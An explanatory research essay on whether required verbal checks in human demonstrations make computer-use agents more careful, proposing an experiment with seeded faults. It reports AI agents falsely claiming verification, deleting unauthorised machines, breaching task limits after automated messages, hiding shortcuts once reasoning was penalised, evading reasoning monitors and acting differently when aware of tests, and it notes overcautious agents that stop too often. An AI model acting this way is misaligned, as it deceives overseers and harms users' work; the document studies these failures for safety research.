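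A model that already associates "prod" with danger may stop without comparing the name with its instructions. Swapping db1 and db2, the two servers confused in the GitLab deletion, is a harder test because neither name suggests danger. If the agent has to run `hostname` to find the name, the experimenter changes the output of that command instead.

An agent might also pass this test by reading server names carefully only when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting.

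### Reasoning that leaves out its grounds

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar experiment on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

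Those models left out something that had influenced them. Stating a check that was never performed is the opposite error, because it reports something that had no influence. *First Try Matters* (2025), which is closer to this problem, examines what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer on five sets of maths problems. This further reasoning mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it.

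The models may still have been checking, since a genuine check will usually confirm a first answer that is usually right, just as a pilot who looks at the flap lever usually finds it in the right place. The study's training experiment is more informative. Models trained on examples with more reflection improved mainly at getting the first answer right, not at correcting wrong ones. Training on administrators' calls might likewise improve an agent's first decision without teaching it to catch mistakes.

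*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each written step influences a model's final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Qwen-2.5 model on problems from the AIME maths competition, an average of only 2.3% of steps scored 0.7 or more. The other steps were not necessarily useless, because a step can also score low when other steps contain the same information. Still, some steps in which the model appeared to verify its work had little effect on the answer.

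All these models are old by current standards, and maths problems involve no destructive commands. The newer evidence comes from agents at work.

### False reports from GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) described several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, during internal use. A monitoring system that reads the agent's reasoning and actions flagged the incidents and wrote the summaries of them.

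In one incident, the agent changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that its script had assigned the expected value instead of calculating it. This "verification" fails the change-the-fact test, because the script would have returned the expected value even if the true value had been different.

According to the summary, the model also "knew it had not" done the work. This is the monitoring system's interpretation of the model's reasoning, so it is less certain than the fact that the model made the false statement.

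In another incident, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a provider's hardware. The agent could not find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

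The agent did make a check, in the sense that it looked up the names and the result changed what it did next. But when it found the names missing, it should have asked the user instead of looking for a substitute. A model trained to gather evidence also has to learn what to do when the evidence doesn't match the instruction. A call that had to state both the instruction and the planned action, such as "asked to delete machine 1, about to delete machine 5", would have made the mismatch obvious to a reader, though perhaps not to the agent.

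OpenAI considers such behaviour rare, although its simulations suggested that seriously unwanted actions in coding work were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. But in simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. The incidents show that a capable model can report a check it did not make, but they do not show that models are getting steadily worse.

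A model can also be more honest in its private reasoning than in its final report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, and examines the cases missed by a monitor that read only the reasoning. In some of these cases, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable and planned to say so, but its final answer could still present unverified work as completed. Anyone looking for false calls therefore needs to compare the reasoning, the commands and the final message.

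For this measure, OpenAI selected coding tasks likely to elicit false reports, including reports of checks the model had not done. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as Sol.

### Considering a rule and breaking it

An agent can also consider the relevant fact and then act against it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. The challenges took place in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's Astra card reports the results.

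When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra exceeded the limits of the task in 60 of 499 attempts. When they ruled out access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra considered the limits in its reasoning every time but still often exceeded them. It often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

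Asking permission is an evidence-gathering check only if the agent waits for an answer and acts on it. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions, so the results may overstate what Astra would do on real systems.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Analyses of the model's internal activity suggest that it is aware at the time that these actions are "transgressive". If that is right, making the model notice the danger would not be enough to prevent these actions.

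### Training on the words

A developer who finds false or careless statements in a model's reasoning might try to penalise them. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described an accidental case of this, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

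Google did not study required calls, but the same problem could easily arise with them. If a developer rewards an agent for writing "checked: test-2" without testing whether it looked, the easiest way for the agent to earn the reward is to write the words without looking. Imitation learning has a milder version of this problem, because it raises the probability of the administrator's words whether or not the model used the screen to produce them.

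The absence of a stated check no longer shows that a capable model didn't check. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. It cites UK AISI results suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

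Such a model could read the server's name and stop without writing anything, as an experienced administrator might after glancing at the prompt. Counting the model's calls would miss this silent check, but its effect on the model's action would reveal it.

Written calls in an agent's reasoning can still help a supervising person or program stop the agent, even if they do not help the agent stop itself. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning was much better at spotting destructive handling of users' work by GPT-5.6 Sol than by GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI notes that this made the behaviour easier to see, but not necessarily more common.

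### Evidence that stating a rule helps

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall written rules against deception and secret actions, and to reason about them before acting. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

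These very large reductions were in what the models did, not only in what they wrote. The researchers warn that the models often recognised that they were being tested. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so it may explain part of the improvement. Serious failures also remained. A model can recall a rule such as "do not deceive the user" from training because the rule is the same in every situation, but it can't recall which server it is connected to today.

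Instructions to stop and ask also seem to help. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with ambiguous requests and similar-looking files or accounts. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction listing the actions that need the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
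|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's unwanted outcomes. It helped Astra, which already had fewer, much less. OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies, so this is some evidence that a model can learn to pause before acting. But the policy tells the agent to get the user's approval, which provides outside information, rather than just to state that it has checked.

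### Checking the action instead of the sentence

A second model can check the agent's work, but like a listener who hears a plausible call, it may accept the words without checking the action. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies "critics", models that review an agent's next step before it happens. A step usually consists of a sentence, such as "double-click on SpecialProjects", and the screen coordinates of the click. Earlier critics relied largely on the sentence, so they could approve a step that sounded sensible even when the click would land somewhere else.

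Lee and colleagues trained a critic to check an agent's proposed clicks. Their program marks the proposed coordinates on the screenshot, and the critic identifies what is under the marker, then judges whether the step fits the task. In 30% of the training examples, they hid the agent's sentence so that the critic could not simply rely on it. They also had a model turn correct steps into plausible mistakes for the critic to find.

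| Average share of tasks completed | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.4% | 31.0% |
| With GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier critic | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| With the new critic | 50.4% | 38.3% |

The earlier critic made the Gemini agent worse, so adding a reviewer does not always help. The new critic also kept a summary of what the agent had already achieved, and Lee and colleagues found that both the summary and the checking contributed to the gains, so the gains don't measure the effect of checking alone. Because the tests measured completed tasks, they also don't show how many destructive actions the critic would prevent.

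For the administrator's agent, the address the command will go to corresponds to the coordinates, so a critic should look up that address rather than rely on what the agent calls out.

### Rewarding careful outcomes

Developers can also train agents to avoid damage without asking them to say anything. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits made by the user. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to GPT-5.2-Codex's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and OpenAI rewarded the model for not undoing them.

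The reward depends on what happens to the user's work, so the agent earns nothing by falsely stating that it has checked. This reward also doesn't require anyone to know what an expert would have looked at. The agent might learn to inspect the files first, or it might become generally reluctant to undo changes.

OpenAI has published two kinds of score for later models. One measures whether an agent avoids destructive actions. The other, added in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), comes from a harder test in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's intact.

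| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.2-Codex, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training, scored only 0.01 higher than its predecessor, which is little evidence that the simulated user helped. GPT-5.3-Codex gained more but did very badly on the harder test. It had apparently become better at leaving users' edits alone in ordinary tasks without learning to tell those edits from its own.

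OpenAI then trained its agents on that distinction. GPT-5.5 also undid its own changes perfectly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.18. This is better evidence that outcome-based training can teach the skill, though OpenAI does not separate the effect of this training from other improvements between the two models.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that in earlier evaluations it had given the models extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table. Some of the earlier rise may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the training, and the lower score for GPT-5.6 does not necessarily mean that its training was worse.

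An agent could also avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so OpenAI added a score for completing a difficult task correctly without overwriting the user's data. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. The database agent should likewise stop on the production server but still delete the right database on the test server.

Outcome-based training also depends on which situations developers think to simulate. An agent could score perfectly at preserving a simulated user's conflicting edits in a project folder and still mishandle a missing virtual machine, or make the `$HOME` mix-up that led GPT-5.6 to wipe home directories in what The Decoder reports as "a handful" of cases.

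## How to collect demonstrations with required checks and test the result

An experiment could show whether required calls make a trained agent more careful, but nobody appears to have run one. The protocol proposed here is based on the evidence on human checks and trained models. Operators would work with invented data on practice servers, including a copy of the production server, so that their mistakes do no harm.

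### Which steps need a call

Operators make a call before a step that is destructive, hard to reverse, or aimed at a target they could easily confuse with another. Dropping the old customer database meets all three conditions. Sending a payment deletes nothing but is hard to reverse, and restarting db1 is easy to reverse, but the operator could restart the wrong server. Listing files needs no call, and neither does deleting a temporary file the operator has just made. The rule is this narrow because people stop paying attention to calls they make all day.

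The rule depends on what a command can do, so a list of dangerous command names is not enough. Such a list would have missed the `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied a live database. Reviewers should therefore search the first recordings for steps where a required call is missing.

### What the call contains

A call has four parts: the target, the state observed, where the operator observed it, and the decision. For the database on the test server, a full call would be:

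> Target: old customer database on test-2. Observed: machine name is test-2. Where: output of `hostname`, run on the database server. Decision: drop the database.

If the operator is on the wrong server, the second part becomes "machine name is prod-1" and the last becomes "stop, connect to test-2".

The operator first copies the target from the written task, then runs `hostname`, and completes the call only once the output is on the screen. The order matters because an operator who saw "prod-1" first might write it in both places. *Look Before You Leap*, a September 2026 paper on agents, similarly fixes the target before anything runs, then uses a simple program to compare the proposed action with it. Having the output on the screen also gives the model evidence that it can learn to gather for itself.

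Operators should speak each call or type it in a window that the screen recording leaves out. Developers can then remove the calls and train a second model on the same work.

### Recording where the operator looked

Operators also rest the mouse pointer on the machine's name while they make the call, so that a screen recording can capture the pointing. The recorder described in *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) saves full-screen video at 30 frames per second and a dense, timestamped log of mouse movements. The open-source recorder in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) can add a microphone track. Developers then need to keep the pointer's whole path, because processing like that of Wang and colleagues would reduce it to its start and end points.

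Gaze is better evidence of looking, and it can now be recorded without a headset. *Development of Gaze Allocation Data Feedback System for Train Drivers* (Suzuki, Kikuchi and Koike, 2025) describes a simulator that tracks drivers' eyes with two cameras and needs no calibration. Software matches each gaze to a signal or sign using positions stored in advance, which works because the simulated view is always the same at a given point on the line. Text in a terminal scrolls, so a program would first have to find the machine's name in each frame.

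Software can also recognise the call itself. Sakaguchi, Kimura and Hayashi (2013), in *Recognizing pointing and calling in the simulator for train-driver's practice*, describe a Japanese training simulator that uses an eye tracker, a depth sensor and a microphone to detect whether a driver looks at a signal, points and calls. They wanted to let a few instructors train many students. Urashima, Toriyama and colleagues (2016), in *A Prototype System of Simple "Finger Pointing and Calling" Evaluation for Nurses*, tried something similar in a hospital, with a microphone and a sensor on the nurse's upper arm.

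A system for administrators could flag every call made before the operator's pointer or gaze had reached the machine's name. A flag would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, since the operator might have read the name earlier. Nor would an unflagged call prove that the operator had taken in the name.

### Seeded faults

Without seeded faults, the recordings would contain few examples of operators stopping and few chances to catch operators who make a call without looking. In the simplest kind of fault, the task names test-2, but the software connects the operator to the copy of the production server.

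Airports have long used seeded faults. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images from a European airport where the projection rate was 2.9%. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch real objects that testers tried to smuggle through. This is good evidence that seeded faults can measure how carefully people look.

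A suitable rate for the recordings might be one planted fault in every ten steps that need a call. This is higher than the rate at airports because the faults must provide training examples as well as test the operators. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets made up a quarter of the displays. People found 75.6% of the other targets, compared with 68.0% without the planted ones, and gave no more false alarms. One in ten is a compromise between the airport rate and the rate in that experiment, and no study has shown it to be the best. At this rate, a model could gain at most 0.47 bits per call by reading the server's name, up from 0.14.

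The faults also need to vary, because Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a kind of target they never planted. Some should involve a wrong file path or an unexpectedly large deletion.

Seeding faults can distort the work it is meant to measure, most obviously if operators recognise the faults. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Tests can be disguised better than this. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed out that laboratory analysts know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test. The centre instead hid test cases among its real ones, and Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts spotted only 51 of 973. Operators should know that some tasks contain faults, as airport screeners do, but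 not which ones.

Feedback is another source of distortion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. Their willingness fell more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Telling an administrator "correct server" after each deletion might therefore teach them that faults are rare. Giving feedback only after a seeded fault, as Becker and colleagues did, would be safer.

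The effects can also outlast the session. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one set of images affected decisions about later ones. An administrator who has encountered a wrong server in one task out of ten may be unusually suspicious the next day. That would do little harm at work, but it could affect the comparison, so each operator should take part in only one arm. The recordings also can't show how often administrators normally stop.

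### Keeping the stopped sessions

Developers must keep every session in which an operator stops, however short, and count a justified stop as a success. They should also keep sessions in which the operator stops, connects to test-2 and finishes the job.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for keeping both. The researchers made pairs of desktop tasks with the same instruction, and one task in each pair contained a hazard such as a fake website or a misleading pop-up. They then trained a model on ordinary completed tasks, on runs that avoided the hazard and finished, and on refusals of harmful requests. The refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding harm, while the runs that avoided the hazard helped the model stay useful at a similar level of safety. The result may not carry over in full, because refusing a harmful request is different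 from noticing the wrong server, but it suggests that training only on abrupt stops would produce an agent that gives up too easily.

### The comparison

The experiment has five arms. Operators are assigned at random to one of four groups, and the fifth arm reuses the silent group's recordings.

| Arm | What operators do | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | Work as usual | Screens and actions |
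| Free think-aloud | Say whatever they are thinking | Screens, actions and speech |
| Required calls | Make calls, finding out the server's name however they like | Screens, actions and calls |
| Required calls with evidence | Run `hostname` or a similar command, then make the call | Screens, actions, command output and calls |
| Reconstructed reasoning | Nothing further | Silent recordings with reasoning added by a model |

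For the last arm, developers could use instructions like those of Lu and colleagues.

All the groups do the same tasks with the same seeded faults, and developers train the same starting model on the same number of demonstrations from each arm. Because calls take time, a second comparison should use the same number of hours from each arm instead. Developers should also train another model on the fourth arm's data with the calls removed. Otherwise, if that arm does best, they won't know whether the calls added anything to the commands.

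In half the tasks, the prompt shows the machine's name. In the other half, the name appears only on a sticker on the monitor, which the recording does not capture. The fourth arm should do much better than the others on the sticker tasks, because only its recordings include a way to find the name. The tasks with the name in the prompt are a fairer test of the calls. If required calls do not beat silent recording on those tasks, they are probably not worth collecting for training.

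The experiment measures four things:

- **Operator errors:** how often operators carry out a destructive step on a seeded wrong target.
- **Time:** how long each step takes, including the check and the call.
- **True calls:** the share of calls that match the server's own records, with seeded faults counted separately.
- **Agent errors:** how often the trained agent carries out a destructive step on the wrong target after the experimenter has switched it.

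The last measure matters most, and it uses the same change-the-fact test as before. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) provide a model in *OSGuard*. They took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already do and made 45 riskier versions. In each, they changed the computer's state but not the instruction, and left a safe way to finish. The agent completed 62.2% of the riskier versions safely and 37.8% unsafely.

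In the database task, the instruction still names test-2 but the open connection is to prod-1, and the agent can reach test-2 by reconnecting. A program should check for damage after every step, as Kang and colleagues' program does, because an agent could delete something and then restore it before a final check. Each switched task also needs an unswitched version, to catch agents that refuse everything.

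### How many trials

Suppose that an agent trained on silent recordings makes a destructive error in 10% of switched trials, and that calls would halve this to 5%. The number of trials needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The answer is about 435 trials per arm, or 2,175 in all. With that many, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) at the usual 5% significance level. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* works through the same percentages for repeat ankle surgery and gets 433, because it rounds the two constants. Raising the power to 90% takes 582 trials per arm, according to *artbin*, a paper on software for planning clinical trials.

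The figure of 435 is a minimum because it covers only one comparison between two arms. Comparing each of the other four arms with silent recording, with a correction for making four comparisons, takes about 620 trials per arm. The figure of 435 also holds only if trials are independent, but an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. With five runs of each task and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of trials needed rises from 435 to 783. Finally, two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so developers should train several per arm.

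The number of trials needed depends even more on the starting error rate. Detecting a halving from 38%, close to the rate of the agent in *OSGuard*, would take fewer than 90 trials per arm, while detecting a halving from 2% would take about 2,300. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, so an experiment with a very capable model would need either many more trials or harder ones.

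To include 435 seeded faults at a rate of one in ten, each group needs 4,350 steps where a fault could occur. With twenty operators per group, each operator would do about 218 of these steps and meet about 22 faults. That is enough to compare groups but not to rate individuals, since Buser and colleagues found that a reasonably reliable score for one screener takes about 100 projected images.

### What it costs

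If each call takes ten seconds, 4,350 calls take about 12 hours per group. That is little time for an experiment, but calling would be more of a burden in daily work, where the same person might do it for months.

Fatigue is harder to predict. At the Japanese drug factory, workers' fatigue was slightly higher during the period of extra calls, but that period lasted only ten working days. Short sessions would help limit fatigue. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could also show when a person's performance dips and they need a break, although with 22 faults per operator the signal would be weak.

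The recordings raise privacy problems because they can contain customers' data, colleagues' voices and a detailed record of where someone looked. Using invented data keeps customers' data out of the recordings, and turning the microphone on only for spoken calls reduces how much it picks up of colleagues' voices. Developers could also store whether the operator's gaze reached the machine's name and delete the eye video. Suzuki and colleagues want drivers not to notice the measurement, so that they look around as they normally would. Developers can use unobtrusive cameras for this purpose, but operators must know about the cameras to consent to them.

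Employers also should not use the results to reward or punish operators. Some airports use screeners' scores this way, but doing so requires far more data per person than this experiment would collect. It would also give operators a reason to learn to spot the seeded faults.

An agent trained this way might also check too much. *Look Before You Leap* treats an occasional wrong refusal as acceptable because the agent can try again, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good. That reasoning is right for a single command, but users who are constantly asked questions tend to turn them off. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask the user a question and may stop when the user expects it to continue. The training data should therefore include many ordinary steps with no call, and the unswitched tasks should count unnecessary checks and questions as well as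 failures to finish.
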